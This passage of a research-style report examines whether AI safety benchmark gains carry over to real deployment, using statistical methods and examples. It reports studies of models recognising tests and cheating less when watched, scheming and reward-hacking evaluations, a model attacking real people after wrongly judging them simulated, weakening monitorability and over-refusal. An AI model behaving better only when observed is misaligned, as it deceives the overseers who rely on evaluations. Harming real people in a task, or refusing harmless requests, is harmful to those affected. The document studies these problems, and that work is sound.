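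Both methods also show similar trends over time. If newer models are better at everything, two tests of unrelated qualities will rank old and new models in a similar order. A stronger check would compare versions of one model that differ only in their safety training.

The judge may also favour OpenAI's models, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. They repeated the ranking with another judge, OpenAI's o3, which reversed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs. But both judges are from OpenAI and could share a bias.

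### Models that recognize a test

Another advantage of deployment simulation over most benchmarks is that its prompts do not look like tests. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model classify each session as a test or real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, and for metagaming, their term for reasoning about how its overseers would judge it. The table includes tests of scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) and reward hacking (cheating to get a higher score).

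| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

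Under Egami and Hartman's rule, looking like a test is a feature of the context, because it hardly varies within these evaluations. A developer therefore can't remove this difference between the evaluations and real use by reweighting the prompts. Roughly one of about 10,000 sessions in the scheming tests passed as real use. Since 95% of ordinary conversations look real, the developer would have to give that one session nearly all the weight to match them. Reweighting by topic or language wouldn't help, because a test about medicine in Hindi can still look like a test.

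Newer models more often recognize that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The report is mainly about whether monitors can still catch an agent that misbehaves, often by reading its reasoning. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than expected. Two of the three measures of recognition above also depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, so a fall in either could mean that the model recognizes fewer tests or only that it mentions them less.

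### How recognition changes a safety gain

A model may recognize that it is being tested without changing its behavior. Even when recognition does change behavior, the measured safety improvement is misleading only if the effect differs between the old and new models.

A small experiment suggests how large this effect can be. For the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task that invited cheating. Half of the comparison used the original prompt, and the other half added an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

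| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Safety gain | 23 points | 46 points |

Adding one sentence to the prompt doubled the gain from replacing Fable 5.1 with 5.2. The task was the same with and without that sentence, so reweighting tasks could not have revealed the difference. The experiment used a single artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Even the prompt without the sentence was an obvious trap, so the gain in ordinary use may differ from the 23 points measured with that prompt.

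Models can also behave worse in safety evaluations than in deployment. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety evaluations and in comparable real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

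Telling the models only that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the evaluation's objective shifted success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. This may explain why the added line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, because that line described what the benchmark measured, although the models and tasks were different. It also suggests that if two models behave equally well in real use but the new one is better at guessing what a test is for, the test will show an improvement that users never see.

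Researchers can also alter a model's internals to suppress its recognition of tests. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic turned down internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more, bringing its results closer to those of its predecessor, Sonnet 4. Some of the newer model's measured gain therefore seems to have depended on recognizing the tests. But turning down these features may impair the model in other ways, which could also increase misbehaviour.

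To correct a measured safety gain for test recognition, a developer needs to know how recognition changes the model's behavior, as well as how often it occurs. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigation of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices were safer or less safe, or by how much. A developer could estimate the effect on a gain by running both models on the same tasks with and without signs of a test, then comparing the two gains.

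A model can also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real.

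### Targets that change over time

A forecast that matches current users may be less accurate a month later. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour while the same model was in use. In the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between that model and the next. In the categories with the largest variation, the rate varied more between models. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so users' behaviour does not account for all of the weekly variation. The researchers based their forecasts on old conversations from a long period, and they now think using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

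The delay is longer for a published benchmark, because its prompts stay the same until someone replaces them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One developer described a recent wave of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older benchmark would not cover. Another, who works on mental health, described "playing catch up" with online communities that keep finding ways around safeguards. In the running example, such users would send more indirect requests. If the indirect share rose from 20% to 50%, the safety gain would fall from 15.2 points to 11, even if neither model changed.

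The meaning of "unsafe" can also change. One developer suggested that people's expectations of a model change as it becomes more familiar in their community. If so, the benchmark would need a revised scorer as well as new prompts.

The developers worried more about other problems, such as models training on published prompts. One said that a prompt is valid only until somebody shares it, and he gives each of his datasets an estimated expiry date. He was the only one of the five who regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had made no updates since publication and planned none. One of them had intended to update his, but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone was using it. Another found new data too hard to obtain.

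The participants who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They relied on continually changing internal evaluations that draw on user logs, feedback and deliberate attacks. Li and colleagues found their participants through professional contacts and social media, and five people can't represent the field. But the participants' accounts fit the WildChat results, in which private, recent conversations gave better forecasts than public, older ones. Companies rarely share their internal evaluations, so outsiders have to judge safety claims using public prompts, which are the most likely to be out of date.

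Developers can also update an evaluation with failures from real use. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal deployment and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring and changed the model's training, so the safer behaviour may have had several causes. Tests made from past incidents cover only the failures that somebody noticed.

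## Inferring direction and size from several benchmarks

Outsiders can't replay private logs, so they usually judge a new model from a table of its results on several public benchmarks. A single benchmark, however large, gives no information about how much a gain changes from one collection of prompts to another, but with several, people can test whether the gain keeps its direction and roughly estimate how much its size varies.

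Suppose a developer measures safety gains of 15, 12, 3, 8 and −2 percentage points on five benchmarks, each with a standard error of 2 points. The new model did slightly worse than the old one on the fifth benchmark.

### Testing whether the gain stays positive

In Egami and Hartman's test for the sign of an effect, the researcher deliberately includes different kinds of participants, versions of the treatment, outcome measures or settings, and estimates the effect in each. The test relies on the range assumption that the effect in the target lies between the smallest and largest true effects in the study. If all of those true effects are positive, the effect in the target is positive too, whatever its size.

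The assumption that the target's gain lies within the range of the benchmarks' gains is much weaker than the assumption that the gain is the same everywhere, but it can still be false. If the target is no different in kind from the five benchmarks, so that its gain is equally likely to have any rank among the six, there is a one-in-three chance that its gain is the lowest or highest and falls outside the range of the other five. Egami and Hartman advise including cases where the effect is expected to be unusually small or large. For a safety gain, one such case might be a benchmark of long tasks with tools, where the developer expects the new training to help least.

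To show that all the effects are positive, the researcher needs a one-sided p-value below 0.05 for each of them. (Here the p-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if the true gain were zero.) The researcher does not have to correct for running several tests, because every one of them has to pass. But a single failure leaves the result inconclusive, so Egami and Hartman also use a partial conjunction test, which asks whether at least r of the K effects are positive. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and calculates

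(K − r + 1) × the r-th smallest p-value.

If fewer than r effects are positive, at least K − r + 1 are not, and the multiplier allows for the chance that one of these produced a small p-value by luck. If the result for r is lower than the result for r − 1, the researcher uses the result for r − 1 instead.

| Claim about the five benchmarks | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 true gains are positive | 3 × 0.00003 | 0.0001 |
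| At least 4 are positive | 2 × 0.067 | 0.13 |
| All 5 are positive | 1 × 0.84 | 0.84 |

The developer has strong evidence of a gain on at least three of the five benchmarks. This does not establish that the effect in the target is positive, because the range may still extend below zero. Only the claim in the last row would establish that, and only under the range assumption.

Even so, the count can show where an effect is weak. Egami and Hartman applied the test to four survey experiments in the United States and Denmark on whether party loyalty affects how much credit people give the government for good economic news. The test supported the predicted direction for 11 of 12 estimates for opposition supporters but only 8 of 12 for supporters of the governing party, and most of the exceptions came from Denmark.

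### When agreement in sign is informative

Two studies can disagree because an effect differs between settings or because the researchers used different methods. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, call studies harmonized if they compare the same two conditions and measure the outcome in the same way. They prove that the true effects in harmonized studies share a sign exactly when the mechanism works in the same direction in every setting. Without harmonization, the signs can differ even if the mechanism always works in the same direction, or match even if it reverses between settings.

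Scorers can easily cause this problem. In the earlier example of 100 harmful requests, the new model gained 35 points under the strict scorer and none under the lenient one. If its five vague answers had been detailed, it would have lost 5 points under the lenient scorer. The two results would then have opposite signs even though the models and prompts were identical, so we couldn't use the disagreement to tell whether the gain depends on the prompts.

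Adding benchmarks reduces the influence of random error, but Slough and Tyson prove that adding studies can never shrink the set of cases in which signs differ only because of design, and may enlarge it. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found more variation between scorers than between prompt sets, so standardizing the scorer is a good first step. A developer who kept the responses can rescore all of them with one scorer.

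This advice seems to conflict with Egami and Hartman's recommendation to vary the outcome measure on purpose. The developer should hold the scorer fixed to find out whether the gain depends on the kind of prompt, but needs several scorers to cover the possible definitions of "unsafe" if the target's definition is uncertain. Running every scorer on every set of prompts serves both purposes.

In *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation* (2024), Slough and Tyson argue that external validity belongs to a mechanism rather than a single finding, and that anyone who pools studies must state what connects them. To pool the five benchmarks, the developer would need a reason to expect one change in training to affect all five. Without that reason, the average gain is open to Pearl's objection to averaging unlike studies.

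### Predicting the gain on a sixth benchmark

If the developer does have such a reason, the average gain is 7.2 points and the standard deviation between benchmarks is 6.8. Two different intervals follow from these figures. The first is for the average gain over the whole collection of benchmarks from which the five came:

7.2 ± 2.78 × 6.8 × √(1/5), or about −1.3 to 15.7 points.

The second, called a prediction interval, is for the gain on one more benchmark:

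7.2 ± 2.78 × 6.8 × √(1 + 1/5), or about −13.6 to 28.0 points.

The multiplier 2.78 comes from the t-distribution, which accounts for estimating the standard deviation from only five results. The extra 1 under the second square root represents the variation between benchmarks, which running more benchmarks doesn't reduce. With 50 benchmarks and the same average and spread, the first interval would shrink to between 5.3 and 9.1 points, but the second would still run from −6.7 to 21.1.

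Someone choosing a model for a particular product needs the second interval, because the product is a single new case rather than an average of cases. The same calculation gives about a one in five chance that a sixth benchmark would show a loss. The five results are therefore moderate evidence that safety will also improve elsewhere, but very weak evidence of how much.

The calculation assumes that the sampling error on each benchmark is negligible. Here it accounts for about 9% of the variance between the results, so ignoring it has little effect. If each benchmark were small enough to have a standard error of 6 points, most of the apparent variation could be noise. The calculation also assumes that gains are roughly normally distributed, and five results are too few to confirm that. If the new model fails badly in some rare setting, large losses would be more common than the interval suggests.

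The most doubtful assumption is exchangeability, which means that nothing known in advance distinguishes the sixth benchmark from the first five. It would hold if all six had been drawn at random from one collection. But developers choose their benchmarks, and may choose ones that resemble their training data. Several benchmarks may also share prompts or a judge, and the prediction that matters is often about a product with tools and real users, not another benchmark. A regular relationship between scores, like "accuracy on the line" in image classification, could support a narrower prediction, but a change in safety training may break that relationship.

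### How much the same programme varies

Development economists have enough repeated studies to measure this kind of variation. Vivalt (2020) collected evaluations of similar programmes from many places in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* Vivalt's slides on the study cover 635 evaluations of 20 types of programme, including deworming, bed nets, cash transfers and contract teachers. Of those evaluations, 474 were randomized trials.

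According to the slides, someone using the existing studies to predict the sign of another study's result would have been right 67% of the time. Predictions of size were much worse, typically off by 2.15 times the average effect. In the five-benchmark example, that ratio is about 1. Sampling error accounted for only 9% of the variation between results, so larger studies would have removed little of that variation.

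Differences between the studies explained an appreciable part of the remaining variation. Vivalt found smaller effects in programmes run by governments than in those run by academics or non-governmental organizations, even after controlling for sample size. This is consistent with the Kenyan trial of contract teachers and is based on far more studies. A developer could likewise record whether each benchmark involves tools, which languages it covers and how it scores responses, but five results are too few to estimate the influence of more than one or two such features.

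Counting significant results is a poor way to measure this variation. A forum post, *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, quotes an early version of Vivalt's paper, in which a positive and significant result had a 61% chance of being followed by an insignificant one. This figure may overstate how often effects fail to recur, because an insignificant result can still be positive and a small study often misses a real effect. Slough and Tyson warn that informal comparisons of "significant" with "null" results find disagreement far too often. In the five-benchmark example, the gain of 3 points is not significant at the 5% level, but it has the same sign as the gain of 15.

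### Early sites and reported benchmarks

Even a hundred trials can mislead if the early ones were run in favourable places. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) studied a programme in which the company Opower mailed American households a report comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, 58 utilities had tested the programme in 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households.

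Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average effect at the next 101, adjusting for recorded differences between the households. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points of energy use, even though conditions looked favorable for extrapolating: the trials were large, randomized and spread across the country. Press reports based on early sites put the savings at about 2%, so the error would be between a fifth and a third of the effect, which is too small to reverse its sign.

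The early sites differed from the later ones in ways that affected the results. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities started with households that used a lot of energy, which had more to save, and extended the programme to others later. For-profit utilities tended to join late and saw smaller effects. An even earlier academic study of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb found effects three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites. Allcott doubts that even all 111 trials would support an unbiased prediction for the whole country, because the participating utilities still differed from the rest.

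Nobody had to hide a bad result for this to happen. It made sense for utilities to start where the programme would save most. Similarly, a developer may train a model against the failures that are easiest to measure and then report the benchmarks that measure them.

Leaving out bad results makes the problem worse. If the developer in the example omits the benchmark with the 2-point loss, the average gain rises from 7.2 points (95% interval −1.3 to 15.7) to 9.5 points (1.2 to 17.8), and an inconclusive result becomes a significant one. Now suppose a change in training has no average effect, but its gains vary between benchmarks with the same standard deviation of 6.8 points. The developer would see an improvement on about half the benchmarks. If the developer reported only those, readers would see an average gain of about 5.4 points and no losses.

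Sign tests and prediction intervals cannot correct for missing results. A developer could prevent selective reporting by publishing the list of benchmarks before testing the new model and then reporting the results on all of them. The listed benchmarks might still over-represent prompts like those in the training data, as Opower's first sites over-represented responsive customers.

### Modest gains from safety prompts

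Independent tests of similar fixes are less open to this bias, because no single developer chooses which results to publish. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks that test how agents behave. They report that prompt-level safety interventions, such as telling an agent to watch for risks, lowered unsafe rates by only 5–10% on four benchmarks. One covers professional work in 51 occupations, another covers household robots, and the other two cover groups of agents in which at least one is malicious or compromised.

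These results are better evidence about direction than about size. The tasks are very different, so a small improvement on all four suggests that the benefit does not depend on one kind of task. But the teams tried different interventions, so they did not compare the same two conditions. It is also unclear whether the review's "5–10%" means percentage points or a relative reduction. On the benchmark of professional work, where most models had unsafe rates of about 50% or more, a 5–10% relative reduction would be a gain of only a few points. On the household benchmark, prompting the model to reason about safety also made it complete fewer tasks. Li and colleagues took these results from the benchmarks' own papers and did not verify them.

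They ran their own comparison of 12 models on four benchmarks. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.10, no more than chance would produce. One reason is that 10 of the 11 models in the calculation scored exactly zero on one benchmark, so it barely ranked them. The differences among the other three benchmarks' rankings were more substantive.

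| Benchmark | What it tests | Grok 4.20 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gain from replacing Grok with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Carrying out harmful requests | 74% | 6% | 68 points |
| ODCV-Bench | Breaking rules to meet a target | 67% | 12% | 55 points |
| InjecAgent | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| AgentDojo | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 40% | 100% | −60 points |

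The average gain is about 16 points, but no single benchmark shows a gain close to that. For a company whose agent reads untrusted web pages, the most relevant benchmarks are the two that test hidden instructions, which show a gain of 2 points on one and a loss of 60 on the other. Adding more benchmarks of harmful requests would raise the average without making the replacement any safer for that company.

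### Common causes of agreement

When several benchmarks agree, one underlying change may have affected them all, such as a gain in general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety scores with general capability across dozens of models and found that many of the scores rose with both capability and the computing power used in training. The title refers to the risk that developers present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

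Later studies have found a less uniform pattern. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. For example, a question on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, may ask whether a man or a woman is strong when the text does not say. A model that picks the man may be biased or may just reason poorly.

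Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Five benchmarks that all use an AI judge may therefore agree partly because of the judge.

How researchers calculate a benchmark's score can also affect whether it tracks capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether a recorded agent session was unsafe. Its main score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe sessions that a model correctly recognized, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16. The main score also rewards a tendency to call sessions unsafe, since a model that always did so would beat 5 of the 21 models tested.

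A safety gain that comes from capability can still be real. If an old model gave dangerous medical advice because it lacked knowledge, a more knowledgeable one is safer. The gain should carry over to settings where knowledge prevents harm, but it could reverse where greater ability creates new ways to cause harm. In Wang and colleagues' data, knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

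However, correlations across a few models are unreliable. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Gringras's reliability coefficient was so uncertain for much the same reason.

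Another common cause is a greater willingness to refuse. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed 134 models with complete results on eight safety benchmarks. They needed three traits to fit the data well, which together explained 77% of the variation between models, compared with 47% for one trait. They interpret the three as strictness in refusing, truthfulness and the handling of harm that depends on context. Strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, and each had a correlation of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that sound dangerous.

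When gains on several benchmarks share a cause, a prediction interval based on them is too narrow. Suppose a new model refuses more often and gains 10, 11, 12, 11 and 11 points on five benchmarks of harmful requests. The 95% prediction interval for a sixth runs from about 9 to 13 points. But if the main danger in the target is false medical information, refusing more often may not help, and the gain could be zero. The interval doesn't include this possibility because it is calculated from the spread between the five gains, which doesn't reflect what the benchmarks have in common.

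A developer can check for a shared cause by adding tests that the cause would affect differently. If stricter refusal explains the gain, the new model should also refuse more harmless requests, and its truthfulness should hardly change. If the two versions being compared score equally on capability tests, greater capability is unlikely to explain the gain. The close match between the WildChat and Petri rankings needs the same kind of check.
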